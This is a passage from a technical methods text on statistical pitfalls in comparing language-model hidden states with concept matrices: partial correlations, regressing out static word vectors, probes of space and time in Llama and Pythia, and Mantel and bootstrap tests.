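The lexical-only and residualized shares can validly add up to more than 100%, as they do here (146%), because they measure different things. The lexical-only share measures how well wording matches the concepts, and the residualized share measures how well the model matches them after wording is removed. In the main example, the corresponding figures are 110% (0.55 out of 0.50) and 42% (0.21 out of 0.50, with wording removed from the hidden states only).

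The block contrast is proportional to the correlation with a concept matrix of zeros and ones, so the shares are ratios of correlations. With 62 same-concept pairs out of 703, the raw contrast corresponds to a correlation of about 0.30 and the residualized one to about 0.19. The concepts therefore explain roughly 9% of the variance in the raw similarities and 3.6% of the variance in the residuals. The share that remains after residualizing is 63% when measured by correlation and 40% when measured by variance explained. Even the raw similarities give a Rand index of only 0.14, so items that share a concept are more similar on average but don't form clean clusters.

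Paraphrasing retained much more structure than residualization, likely in part because it removes less. Feng and colleagues prohibited template phrases in the rewrites, but rewrites of two items on the same concept can still share the concept's key terms. Residualization removes the effect of every shared word, including words that two items share because they are about the same concept.

The share retained after paraphrasing also varied widely around the average, from 24% to 135% across the nine concepts. In two public surveys, one of US federal employees and one of vocational interests, it was 107% and 127% overall, while lexical features alone reproduced 76% and 80% of the raw contrast. Feng and colleagues attribute shares above 100% to the removal of wording shared by items on different concepts. Averaging over 30 rewrites probably also reduces noise, which would raise the contrast even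 if wording had no effect.

### A control that changes nothing

A partial correlation can also be almost equal to the raw one. In *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025) studied 40 German nouns ranging from concrete to abstract. Their concept matrix gave the difference in rated concreteness between each pair of words, and they controlled for differences in word frequency, length and typical spelling distance from other words. For BERT and GPT2, they used the token embeddings at layer 0.

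| Vectors | Spearman correlation with concreteness | After controlling for frequency, length and spelling |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| word2vec | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| BERT base | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| BERT large | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| GPT2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The formula explains why so little changed. If the surface and concept matrices don't correlate, the numerator stays at $r_{HC}$ and the denominator can only raise the score. Iaia and colleagues had selected most of the concrete and abstract words to match in frequency, length and spelling, so the two matrices were nearly uncorrelated from the start. The result shows that the matching worked, but it isn't evidence about co-occurrence, which none of the controls measured.

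They also had 40 people pick the odd one out from every possible set of three nouns. The matrix built from these choices correlated with concreteness at 0.53 after the same controls, but with none of the controls after controlling for concreteness. FastText and word2vec correlated with the human matrix at 0.51 and 0.53, above BERT large at 0.37 and GPT2 at 0.14. In a further analysis, they removed concreteness from the word vectors instead of controlling for a matrix.

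### Brain studies and the choice of control

The formula treats $B$ and $C$ alike, so the researcher decides which one to label "surface". *Compositionality in the semantic network* (Ciapparelli, Marelli and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed brain scans of 85 people reading two-word phrases such as *ski jacket*. It controlled for concreteness, which Iaia and colleagues treated as the concept, along with word frequency, scanner run and the number of letter changes needed to turn one phrase into another. It built its hypotheses about meaning from static word2vec vectors, which studies of language models usually use as a control. In partial Spearman RSA, a matrix based on multiplying the two words' vectors correlated with activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus, a region involved in language (p = 0.011, against a threshold of 0.0125).

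Researchers can also use competing hypotheses about meaning as controls for one another. In *Concept-Level Semantic Representations Remain Decodable in Chronic Post-Stroke Aphasia*, Swiderski, Bohland and colleagues (2026) scanned eight healthy adults and six people with aphasia, a language impairment, while the participants silently thought of features of 57 pictured things. The researchers regressed visual similarity out of the brain matrix, then compared the brain matrix with four others: Exp48, which uses ratings of sensory, motor and emotional experience; word2vec; GloVe; and WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. Each partial correlation controls for the other three matrices. The table gives averages for the healthy adults.

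| Matrix | Raw correlation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Exp48 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Word2vec | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| GloVe | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| WordNet | −0.02 | −0.08 |

Only Exp48 had results that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Its partial correlation of 0.11 in the group with aphasia was not significant after the correction.

Exp48 clearly adds something that the static vectors lack. The low figures for word2vec and GloVe are harder to interpret. Both come from co-occurrence and each was a control for the other, so anything they shared was credited to neither. To measure the total contribution of co-occurrence, a researcher would have to add both matrices to the regression at once and measure the joint gain. The same applies to a language-model study with fastText, GloVe and layer 0 as separate controls, since each can appear to contribute almost nothing even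 if together they explain most of the match.

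## Removing static word vectors from the hidden states

Researchers can predict each hidden state from the item's static word vector, subtract the prediction, and compute distances from the remainder. This usually removes more than a partial correlation, which corrects the distances afterwards, because the prediction can weight each dimension of the static vectors separately.

### Subtracting a prediction from every vector

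Let $A$ be a table of hidden states at one layer, with one row per item, and let $S$ be a table of static vectors for the same items. For Llama-2-7B, each row of $A$ has 4,096 numbers, while a row of $S$ typically has 300. After centring both tables on their training averages, the researcher uses ridge regression to find the map

$$B=\arg\min_{B}\;\lVert A-SB\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert B\rVert^2=(S^\top S+\lambda I)^{-1}S^\top A .$$

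Cross-validation within the training items determines the penalty $\lambda$. The researcher then applies the map to new items and keeps the residual:

$$R=A-SB.$$

Each row of $R$ is still a vector of 4,096 numbers, so any analysis of hidden states also works on these rows. A linear probe can test what information they still contain, or the distances between them can form a new RDM to correlate with the concept matrix.

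Toneva, Mitchell and Wehbe (2022), in *Combining computational controls with natural text reveals new aspects of meaning composition*, used this method to isolate meaning that individual words lack, such as the implied *eating* in "Mary finished the apple". They predicted ELMo's vector for a stretch of text from the static vectors of 25 consecutive words, subtracted the prediction, and used the residual to predict brain scans of nine people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. The full vectors predicted a significant share of activity in all eight language regions tested. The residual did so in only two, the anterior and posterior temporal lobes, which shows that it was not just noise.

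Toneva and colleagues joined the 25 word vectors end to end instead of averaging them, so the subtraction can also remove information that depends on word order. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" have the same averaged vector, so the map makes the same prediction for both, and subtracting that prediction leaves the difference between their hidden states unchanged. Their joined vectors differ, because *dog* is the second word in one sentence and the fifth in the other. A map with separate weights for each position can therefore predict, and remove, some of the information about who is chasing whom. Averaged vectors are the better control if the concept matrix describes events.

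The subtraction removes only linear dependence. As Toneva and colleagues acknowledge, a network can also transform a single word's vector nonlinearly without using any context, and the result may remain in the residual. In RSA on single words in a fixed prompt, the word is the only part of the input that varies, so every difference between hidden states is a function of the word, possibly a nonlinear one. A residual in this setting is therefore not evidence that the model used information from other words.

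The method of linear removal may matter less. *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models* (2022) used ridge regression to remove linguistic properties from BERT's vectors and obtained similar results with iterative null-space projection, which repeatedly finds directions that predict a property and projects them out.

### One coefficient against a whole map

Matrix regression multiplies all the static distances by the same coefficient. A small example shows how much this can miss. Suppose the static vectors have two dimensions, one for category (animal or tool) and one for frequency (common or rare):

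- *dog*: (1, 1)
- *lynx*: (1, −1)
- *hammer*: (−1, 1)
- *awl*: (−1, −1)

Suppose also that the model's hidden states contain only the first number. The squared Euclidean distances are then as follows.

| Pairs | Static vectors | Hidden states | Concept: same category |
|---|---|---|---|
| *dog–lynx*, *hammer–awl* | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| *dog–hammer*, *lynx–awl* | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| *dog–awl*, *lynx–hammer* | 8 | 4 | 1 |

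The hidden states are the first column of the static vectors, so a map that gives the first dimension a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0 predicts them exactly and leaves a residual of zero. Partial correlation does not detect this dependence. The hidden states match the concept matrix perfectly, and both correlate with the static matrix at 0.5, so the partial correlation is (1 − 0.25)/0.75 = 1, which would suggest that static vectors explain none of the match.

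In general, the squared distance between two predictions is

$$\lVert s_iB-s_jB\rVert^2=(s_i-s_j)\,BB^\top(s_i-s_j)^\top .$$

If $BB^\top$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, this equals the static distance times one coefficient, as in matrix regression. Otherwise, the map can weight each dimension separately and combine dimensions. With 300 dimensions, $BB^\top$ has 45,150 distinct entries. *Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics*, a study of object perception, describes such a mapping as stretching, squeezing and shearing the model's space.

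This flexibility makes the control stricter, but a good prediction doesn't prove that the hidden states derive from the static vectors. In *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated brain responses from a known set of features. They compared this set with a second one that replaced some features with random values, while preserving the correlations with the other features. Fitting separate weights improved the match to new data for both sets, but didn't consistently make it easier to identify which set had generated the responses.

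Matrix regression is still necessary for controls that exist only as pairwise measures, such as Jaccard similarity. A researcher can also combine the two methods by subtracting static vectors from the hidden states and then controlling for word overlap in the new RDM.

### Why the distances do not simply subtract

The residual's RDM is not the original RDM minus the RDM of the predictions. Write $p_i$ for the prediction for item $i$ and $r_i$ for its residual. Then

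$$\lVert a_i-a_j\rVert^2=\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert^2+\lVert r_i-r_j\rVert^2+2(p_i-p_j)\cdot(r_i-r_j).$$

The last term is zero for every pair only if the predictions and residuals lie in orthogonal directions. If the differences in predictions and residuals have lengths 3 and 4, the squared distance is 25 when they are at right angles, 49 when they point the same way and 1 when they point in opposite directions.

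Ordinary regression makes the residuals uncorrelated with the static vectors across the training items, but it doesn't guarantee that the predicted and residual parts of each hidden state are at right angles. As a result, the cross term in the squared distance averages zero over all training pairs but can be large for any one pair. The researcher therefore has to recompute the distances from the residual vectors.

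If the map predicts an item's hidden state almost perfectly, cosine distance still counts the tiny residual as much as any other, even though its direction may be mostly noise. Squared Euclidean distance without rescaling gives small residuals less influence, so it is worth checking whether the two measures lead to the same conclusion.

### Why small item sets need a separate training set

A map from 300 dimensions can fit 300 items almost perfectly, whatever the items are. If the researcher fits the map on the same items used in the RDM, subtracting its predictions may remove everything, including structure unrelated to the static vectors. The problem shrinks with more items but doesn't disappear. The next table gives the share of variance in the hidden states that 300 columns of random numbers would explain on average in an unpenalised regression.

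| Items used to fit the map | Variance explained by chance |
|---|---|
| 40 | 100% |
| 300 | 100% |
| 500 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 30% |
| 5,000 | 6% |
| 30,000 | 1% |

A ridge penalty lowers these figures, but it can't make a fit on 40 items reliable. Cosine distance can hide the failure because it produces an ordinary-looking RDM even from residuals close to zero. Using the model's own layer 0 as the control makes the problem worse, because its 4,096 dimensions can fit about 4,000 items exactly.

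The remedy is to fit the map on items other than those being analysed. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (2019) tested this on predictions of gender from brain scans, with brain size as the confound. Regressing out brain size over the whole dataset made the predictions worse than they should have been, and in some realistic simulations significantly worse than chance. Doing the regression within each round of cross-validation removed the bias. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* also advises estimating a confound's effect on the training data only.

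Iaia and colleagues applied this procedure to the 40 German nouns from their human similarity task. They predicted word vectors from automatically generated concreteness ratings, using up to 771 words for training, and subtracted the predictions from the vectors of the 40 nouns. This lowered the RDMs' correlations with the human matrix by 20.6% on average, with the largest drop (26%) for word2vec. Removing word frequency, length or spelling instead changed the correlations by less than 7.6%.

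Copying this design with static vectors as the control would require many more training words. A concreteness rating is one number, so the subtraction removes at most one direction. A 300-dimensional control needs a map with 300 coefficients for every dimension of the hidden state, and 771 words are too few to estimate them well. The error in the map also has a particular form. If $B$ is the ideal map and $\hat B$ the estimate, the residual for a new item is

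$$a-s\hat B=(a-sB)+s(B-\hat B).$$

The second part is a linear function of the static vector, so a badly estimated map leaves static structure in the residual or adds some. Without a penalty, training on 771 words would add error equal to roughly 64% of the true residual variance, compared with about 6% for 5,000 words.

Fitting the map on the analysed items thus tends to remove too much, and fitting it on too few other items removes too little. Which error is worse depends on the claim. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026), which subtracts phoneme information from the vectors of speech models, notes that removing too much would only strengthen its conclusion. Similarly, a concept matrix that still matches the residual after too much has been removed is more convincing evidence. If the match disappears, the researcher has to rule out overfitting before attributing the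 original match to wording.

### Places and dates as a test case

The most detailed use of this method on language models is in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) wanted to know whether models learn a coherent picture of the world or only a large collection of superficial statistics. Their datasets included 39,585 places, such as cities, lakes and buildings, and 37,539 historical figures. They ran each name through Llama 2 and trained linear probes on the hidden state of the name's last token to predict a place's latitude and longitude or a figure's year of death.

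In Llama-2-7B, the probes at 60% of the network's depth reached an $R^2$ on new items of 0.88 for places and 0.79 for year of death. The corresponding scores in Llama-2-70B were 0.91 and 0.84. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes did only slightly better. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models learn linear representations of space and time.

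Barenholtz repeated the analysis with static vectors in place of the hidden states, and also with hidden states he extracted himself from Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B. The analysis uses probes rather than RSA, and a probe's score measures how much information is available, not how the model arranges the items.

The next table compares the representations on the 5,984 test places and 4,707 test figures that have a Wikipedia2Vec entity vector, which is a static vector for one Wikipedia article. The two numbers for places are latitude and longitude.

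| Representation | Places, $R^2$ | Median error (km) | Year of death, $R^2$ | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| fastText, averaged over the name | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 | 0.62 | 160 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged over the name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec entity vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
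| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

Averaged word vectors explain about half or more of the variation. Entity vectors match Pythia on coordinates and come close to Llama on year of death. Pythia's median error for places is half that of the entity vectors, despite the similar $R^2$. $R^2$ depends heavily on the largest errors, so two representations can have the same score even if one locates a typical place much more precisely.

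The words near a name give some idea of what the static probes use. Barenholtz found that GloVe places eastern locations closer to British spellings such as *learnt* and *organising*, and western ones closer to *ucla* and *purdue*. Individual words correlated with coordinates at up to 0.45, though he selected these words for their extreme values. Removing the directions spanned by 68 country names lowered GloVe's $R^2$ for latitude by about 0.10 from 0.47, compared with a drop of 0.03 for matched random words. Most of the geographic information therefore lies outside those directions.

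### The fall after subtraction

Barenholtz then fitted a map from the static vectors to the hidden states on the training items, subtracted its predictions from the hidden states, and trained new probes on the residuals. With roughly 27,000 training places, a 300-dimensional map is unlikely to overfit much. The ranges in the table cover the different static models and, for places, both coordinates.

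| Model and target | $R^2$ before | $R^2$ after removing static vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, latitude and longitude | 0.88 | 0.27–0.39 |
| Pythia-2.8B, latitude and longitude | 0.76–0.79 | 0.20–0.29 |
| Llama-2-7B, year of death | 0.78 | 0.29–0.33 |
| Pythia-2.8B, year of death | 0.70 | 0.21–0.25 |

The subtraction removed a third or less of the variance in the hidden states but more than half of each probe's score. Barenholtz used two null tests to check that the map had removed something specific.

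The variance-matched null removes a random set of directions that accounts for the same share of variance as the real removal. If any removal of that size lowered the score, this one would too. The shuffled-vector null repeats the real procedure after assigning each static vector to the wrong item. If the regression itself caused the drop, rather than the match between a name and its vector, the score would still drop after shuffling. In both tests, the probes did almost as well as before.

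The shuffled null is convincing, but the variance-matched one is fairly easy to pass. A random direction in Llama's 4,096-dimensional space holds on average 1/4,096 of the variance, so removing a third of the variance takes about 1,400 random directions. Removing them weakens every kind of information slightly but erases none, and a new probe can compensate with the remaining directions. Removing the 300 directions with the most variance would be a harder comparison, because those directions may hold a lot of information whether or not static vectors predict it.

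The size of the fall also follows almost directly from the earlier scores. In a linear model, the residual is uncorrelated with the static vectors, so the $R^2$ of the residual and the $R^2$ of the static vectors add up to the $R^2$ of a probe that uses the hidden states and static vectors together. Barenholtz found that adding static vectors to the hidden states raised $R^2$ by at most 0.01. For Llama's latitude probe, the residual should therefore reach about 0.88 minus the static vectors' score. On the full test set, that score was 0.47 for GloVe and 0.59 for fastText, which leaves 0.41 and 0.29.

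The subtraction therefore confirms that the hidden states contain nearly everything a linear probe can get from the static vectors, but it can't show that the model's geographic information consists of word associations. If a model had learned a map from other evidence, its hidden states would also overlap with static vectors that happen to predict location, and the subtraction would remove the overlap. The shared part of a variance partition is ambiguous in the same way.

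These drops also do not show how much an RSA score would change. At least two thirds of the variance in the hidden states remained, and the average squared distance between items is proportional to the variance. The residuals' RDM could therefore closely resemble the original RDM, even though a probe can recover much less about location from the residuals.

### Country and century

A probe can predict latitude well even if the model has no internal map, a possibility Gurnee and Tegmark raised themselves. If the model has a separate direction for each country, the probe can assign each direction that country's average latitude and place every town at its country's centre. The probe would then have learned the latitudes in its own training, using only the country from the model.

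Barenholtz found that differences between countries account for 96% of the variation in latitude and 97% in longitude, and that differences between centuries account for 99.6% of the variation in year of death. Predicting each place's coordinates from the average for its correct country gives an $R^2$ of 0.96–0.97, well above Llama's. A high score therefore mostly measures how well names are sorted into the right country or century.

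To test for information finer than an item's country or century, he one-hot encoded that label, predicted the hidden states from it and subtracted the prediction. This removed a fifth to a quarter of the variance for places and under 4% for figures, but $R^2$ fell to 0.01 or less for every target in both models.

Some information could remain despite this near-zero score. Only 4% of the variation in latitude lies within countries, so even a correlation of 0.55 with that variation gives an $R^2$ of about 0.55² × 0.04, or 0.01. Barenholtz therefore also subtracted the group averages from the predictions and the true values and correlated the remainders. The table gives these within-group correlations for Llama-2-7B.

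| Removed from the hidden states | Latitude within countries | Longitude within countries | Year within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Country or century | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Country or century, then random directions | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Country or century, then static vectors | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.03 |

Removing country membership from the hidden states raised the within-country correlation for latitude from 0.35 to 0.55. Subtraction can't add information about latitude, so the new probe must have used the existing information better. A probe trained on the full hidden states reduces its error most by fitting differences between countries, while one trained on the residual can only fit differences within them.

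The last row gives the results after removing the static structure that goes beyond country or century, and the row above it is the variance-matched null for this step. Static vectors evidently contain some geographic detail within countries, since removing this structure lowers the correlation for latitude to 0.46. But most of the ordering remains, about 70% for latitude and 54% for longitude by variance explained. Pythia's correlations also fall, from 0.47 to 0.37 for latitude and from 0.49 to 0.34 for longitude.

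In contrast, neither model ordered historical figures within a century well to begin with, and removing the static vectors reduced the correlation from 0.13 to 0.03 in Llama and from 0.09 to 0.00 in Pythia. There is little sign that either model represents dates more finely than by century.

### Barenholtz's reading and the case for context

Barenholtz concludes that successful decoding can't by itself distinguish a representation of the world from associations between words. He doesn't conclude that language models lack such representations. He recommends reporting every decoding result against a static-vector baseline, and asking whether the model's advantage comes from doing the same sorting better or from a different kind of structure. The paper also applies this baseline to claims about pain and emotion, but doesn't subtract the static vectors from the hidden states.

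Processing in context still adds a great deal to what static word vectors capture. Averaging Llama's layer 0 vectors over a name gives an $R^2$ of 0.53 for latitude, 0.60 for longitude and 0.52 for year of death, about the same as other static vectors. Later layers reach 0.88, 0.88 and 0.78. The number of dimensions explains little of this gain, because reducing Llama's hidden states to 300 dimensions lowers the scores by only 0.01–0.02.

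Gurnee and Tegmark found more direct evidence that context matters. Adding ten random tokens before a name noticeably reduced the probes' accuracy in Llama-2-70B, although the name's static vectors did not change.

Barenholtz accepts that most of the improvement across layers comes from processing in context, but argues that this processing mainly places items in the right country or century. The entity vectors partly support this, because word associations are enough to produce much of the remaining accuracy once the right Wikipedia article is supplied. But Llama, which has to identify the entity without being given the article, still locates a typical place about three times as precisely as the entity vectors do.

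Tests on held-out countries don't settle the disagreement. When Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data, the probe for Llama-2-7B tended to put places in roughly the right direction but at the wrong position. The share of other places whose predictions landed closer to a place's true location than its own prediction did rose from 0.07 to 0.17, where chance is 0.5. They called the result weak evidence for a learned map, because a model could also have directions for groups of countries.

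When Barenholtz left whole continents out of the probe's training data, its predictions from every representation were worse than guessing the average coordinates. This is a harsh test of a linear probe. With the Americas left out, for example, the probe has to predict longitudes far to the west of almost everything it was trained on, and the median error was over 140 degrees for both models and both sets of word vectors. The failure may reflect the probe's inability to extrapolate as much as a lack of geographic structure in the representations.

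The language models had a small advantage over the word and entity vectors when tested on periods of history left out of training. Over five held-out periods, $R^2$ was 0.19 for Llama and 0.11 for Pythia, but negative for GloVe, word2vec and the entity vectors. For the three periods with training data from both before and after them, Llama's median error was 97–133 years, compared with 156–183 for GloVe. Each of these periods is little more than 200 years long, so even Llama's errors are too large to order people within a period reliably.

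The order that survives within countries is therefore the best evidence here of geographic structure beyond a linear copy of the static vectors. An RSA could test whether this order also shapes the distances between hidden states by comparing the residual's RDM with real geographic distances, using only pairs of places in the same country. Country membership couldn't produce a match in that test, and the test wouldn't require fitting a probe that has to extrapolate.

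## Why a corrected correlation can still mislead

A partial correlation is evidence of conceptual structure only if the surface matrix captures every effect that wording has on the hidden states. Otherwise some of the wording effect stays in the residuals, where it can be mistaken for an effect of meaning. The significance test can also be unreliable, because distances that share an item aren't independent and because researchers often try many analyses before reporting one.

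### A control that captures only part of the wording

Suppose a layer has no conceptual structure at all. Let $L$ be the true surface similarity of the items, including every feature of their wording that affects the model. Nobody can measure $L$ directly. The hidden-state matrix $H$ correlates with it at 0.8 and the concept matrix $C$ at 0.7, and $H$ and $C$ have nothing else in common. The researcher's surface matrix $B$ correlates with $L$ at 0.8. In standardised form,

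$$h=0.8\,l+e_H,\qquad c=0.7\,l+e_C,\qquad b=0.8\,l+e_B,$$

where the $e$ terms are unrelated to $l$ and to one another. Any two of the three matrices then correlate only through $L$, so each correlation is a product:

$$r_{HC}=0.8\times0.7=0.56,\qquad r_{HB}=0.8\times0.8=0.64,\qquad r_{CB}=0.7\times0.8=0.56.$$

Putting these into the partial-correlation formula gives

$$r_{HC\cdot B}=\frac{0.56-0.64\times0.56}{\sqrt{1-0.64^2}\,\sqrt{1-0.56^2}}=\frac{0.202}{0.768\times0.828}\approx0.32.$$

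A researcher would report that more than half of the correlation remains after controlling for wording, although wording produced all of it.

In general, the numerator is $r_{HL}\,r_{CL}\,(1-r_{BL}^2)$, so the control removes only a fraction $r_{BL}^2$ of the spurious match, which is 64% here. The next table varies only the quality of the surface matrix.

| Correlation between $B$ and $L$ | Partial correlation between $H$ and $C$ |
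|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0 (no control) | 0.56 |

Even a surface matrix that correlates with $L$ at 0.95 leaves a partial correlation of 0.11, which many studies would be glad to report.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the same problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. In 120 simulated days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced this to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33. The ratings had a reliability of 0.4, meaning 40% of their variance came from the temperature. Over 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, the spurious partial correlation was significant 92% of the time.

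Collecting more data makes this worse. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated that, at a reliability of 0.4, the false-positive rate is 12% with 30 observations and strong correlations (0.6), and 76% with 30,000 observations and weak correlations (0.2). As the sample grows, the estimated partial correlation becomes more precise but converges on a nonzero value. Adding items to an RSA therefore makes a significant result more likely when the control is poor.

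Word overlap also measures similarity in wording with error, even though its formula gives the same value every time. It misses synonyms, sentence frames and other features of the wording that affect the model, and repeating the calculation can't reveal what is missing.

One remedy is to calculate how reliable the surface matrix must be for the corrected correlation to stay above zero. If $\rho$ is the reliability of that matrix ($r_{BL}^2$), the score expected from wording alone is $r_{HB}\,r_{CB}/\rho$ instead of $r_{HB}\,r_{CB}$. In the main example of the section on partial correlation, the raw score was 0.50 and the product was 0.33, so wording would explain the whole score at a reliability of 0.33/0.50, or 0.66. At a reliability of 0.8, the partial correlation falls from 0.25 to 0.15. When the true reliability is unknown, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend rerunning the analysis over a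 range of assumed values, and this calculation needs only the three raw correlations.

Using several surface matrices also helps if their errors are unrelated. In the 0.32 example, adding a second such matrix of the same quality lowers the partial correlation to 0.22, and using five lowers it to 0.12. A structural equation model goes further by treating $L$ as a hidden variable and estimating it from what the measures share. This needs care with surface matrices, because word overlap and static word vectors may also share some information about meaning, which the model would treat as wording.

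Westfall and Yarkoni applied structural equation models to data from 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires. In ordinary regressions, the two questionnaires' measures of the same trait often seemed to contribute separately to predicting behaviour. For extraversion, conscientiousness and openness, these contributions almost disappeared once the model allowed for measurement error. Likewise, if GloVe and fastText each explain unique variance in the hidden states, the reason may be that both measure the same co-occurrence statistics imperfectly.

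Allowing for measurement error in the control reduces statistical power. In simulations with a strong confound, detecting a true partial correlation of 0.3 with 80% power required about 80 observations when the control was perfectly reliable, 180 when its reliability was 0.8, and 1,200 when it was 0.4.

### Many pairs, few items

An RDM for 40 items has 780 distances, but they aren't independent, because each item contributes to 39 of them. If one sentence is unusually long, the model may place it far from all the others. If it is also the only sentence about finance, the concept matrix will do the same, so a single coincidence makes 39 distances large in both matrices.

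The Mantel test deals with this by shuffling the item labels of one matrix, so that each row moves together with its column, and recomputing the correlation. After $N$ shuffles, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{r_{\text{shuffled}}\ge r_{\text{observed}}\}}{1+N}.$$

Each shuffled matrix contains the same distances in the same arrangement, so the unusual sentence is still far from everything else, but it now has a random label. The shuffled correlations therefore show how often such a coincidence occurs.

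The number of items also limits how small the p-value can be. In the example with four sentences, three are about animals and one is about marking essays. There are 24 ways to assign the four labels, but the topic matrix has only four versions because it depends only on which sentence is the odd one out. The p-value therefore can't be below 0.25, however well a model fits.

*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (Mathewson, 2026) reports two correlations of 0.13 with very different p-values, both from the encoder of NLLB-200, a translation model with 600 million parameters. In the first analysis, the distances between 88 languages in the encoder correlated with differences in how the languages pronounce basic vocabulary, and a Mantel test gave p = 0.020. In the second, which covered 101 concepts, the similarity of two concepts in the encoder correlated with how often languages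 use one word for both. The reported p-value was about $10^{-20}$, which is roughly what treating the 5,050 pairs of concepts as independent would give. Treating the 3,828 pairs of languages as independent would likewise have given a p-value below $10^{-14}$ instead of 0.020.

A partial Mantel test uses the partial correlation instead of the raw one at every shuffle. It tests whether the partial correlation is larger than expected by chance, but it can't detect an imperfect control. The spurious 0.32 reflects a real association between the residuals, so with enough items it will usually be significant.

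### When shuffling destroys too much

Shuffling is valid only if the items are exchangeable, meaning that any assignment of labels would have been equally likely if the two matrices were unrelated. *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (Guillot and Rousset, 2013) examines what happens when they aren't. Biologists routinely use Mantel tests to compare distance matrices, often for samples from different places.

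Guillot and Rousset simulated two independent variables that each varied smoothly over space, as temperature and elevation do, so nearby places had similar values. Shuffling one variable's values across the map breaks any link between the two, as it should, but it also destroys that variable's smoothness. The shuffled data therefore show how strongly a smooth variable correlates by chance with a patternless one. The correct comparison is between two smooth variables, which correlate strongly by chance far more often.

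With 50 locations and the smoothest variables, the tests found a significant association in 25–40% of cases at a nominal 5% level. With 200 locations, the rate reached 55%. The partial Mantel test, controlling for geographic distance, did little better. A regression on distance removes a steady trend across the map, but not the irregular rises and falls of a smooth variable. Four versions of the shuffling procedure gave the same result. A more realistic simulation, based on the positions and elevations of 196 sites in Cameroon, still had an error rate of 27.5%.

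The average partial correlation in the worst condition was only 0.005, so the estimates weren't too high on average. But they varied much more in both directions than the shuffled values did.

Language data have a similar structure when items come in groups. Suppose a researcher takes 200 sentences from 20 news articles and compares a model's hidden states with ratings of emotional tone. Sentences from one article share a subject and a style, so both the hidden states and the ratings cluster by article. The match between the two sets of clusters depends on 20 articles, but shuffling all 200 sentences separately treats them as 200 independent observations. Controlling for word overlap removes only the part of the clustering that is linearly related to that overlap.

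Later work by Quilodrán, Currat and Montoya-Burgos (2023), *Benchmarking the Mantel test and derived methods for testing association*, narrows the criticism by varying the smoothness of each variable separately. The simple and partial Mantel tests kept their error rates at or below 5% when only one variable was smooth, but failed when both were smooth beyond a fairly low level. A researcher can therefore avoid the problem by spreading each concept evenly over articles, so that the concept matrix doesn't cluster by article. Quilodrán et al. also found that the error rate of matrix regression rose with the number of smooth predictors. Adding surface matrices, which helps with an imperfect control, can therefore make the significance test less reliable.

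Another solution is to shuffle in a way that preserves the structure of each variable. In *Testing the Mantel statistic with a spatially-constrained permutation procedure*, Crabot, Clappe and colleagues (2019) generated random versions of a dataset with the same amount of spatial structure, at the same scales, as the original. This restored correct error rates in all their scenarios. They also subtracted the average correlation of the random versions from the observed one, because the correlation itself was too high when the data had several variables. This inflation grew as the number of variables increased from 1 to 10. The trend is worrying for hidden states with thousands of dimensions, but three data points are too few to extrapolate that far.

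Their method needs a network that specifies which samples are neighbours. For text, the network could link sentences that come from the same document or share many words, and the result would depend on how well these links matched the real dependence between sentences. Shuffling in blocks is simpler. With 20 articles of equal length, a researcher can exchange whole articles to test structure between articles, or shuffle sentences within each article to test structure within articles.

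Mathewson used the second approach for languages, shuffling only within subfamilies such as closely related European languages. The correlation with pronunciation was 0.65 over 321 pairs (p = 0.0001), compared with 0.13 overall. It was still 0.57 for the 53 pairs with different writing systems, so shared spelling can't account for all of it. These results support a claim only about related languages.

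### Resampling the items

A permutation test shows whether a match could be due to chance, but not how much the match would change with different items. That variation matters more when comparing a score before and after a control. Researchers estimate it with the bootstrap, which draws items at random from the original set, with replacement, and repeats the entire analysis on each sample.

Drawing items with replacement repeats some of them. The distance between an item and its copy is zero in every matrix, so including these pairs would raise the correlation. In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) leave them out, which removes about 1 in 40 pairs when there are 40 items. In simulations based on a vision network, this procedure estimated the variability of RSA scores accurately for 40 or more items. With fewer items it overestimated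 the variability, which makes the tests too cautious.

A significance test can also mislead if it ignores variation between stimuli. Schütt and colleagues simulated two models that performed equally well over 1,000 stimuli, then tested them on a smaller sample. Tests that allowed for variation between experimental subjects but not between stimuli found a false difference in up to 60% of cases, and the rate rose with the number of subjects. Testing 20 language models on the same 40 words and computing a standard error over the models creates the same problem. The result may hold for other models on these 40 words but not for other words.

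To generalise over both, the researcher can resample models and items. Simply resampling both at once counts the measurement noise three times, so Schütt and colleagues combine three bootstrap variances:

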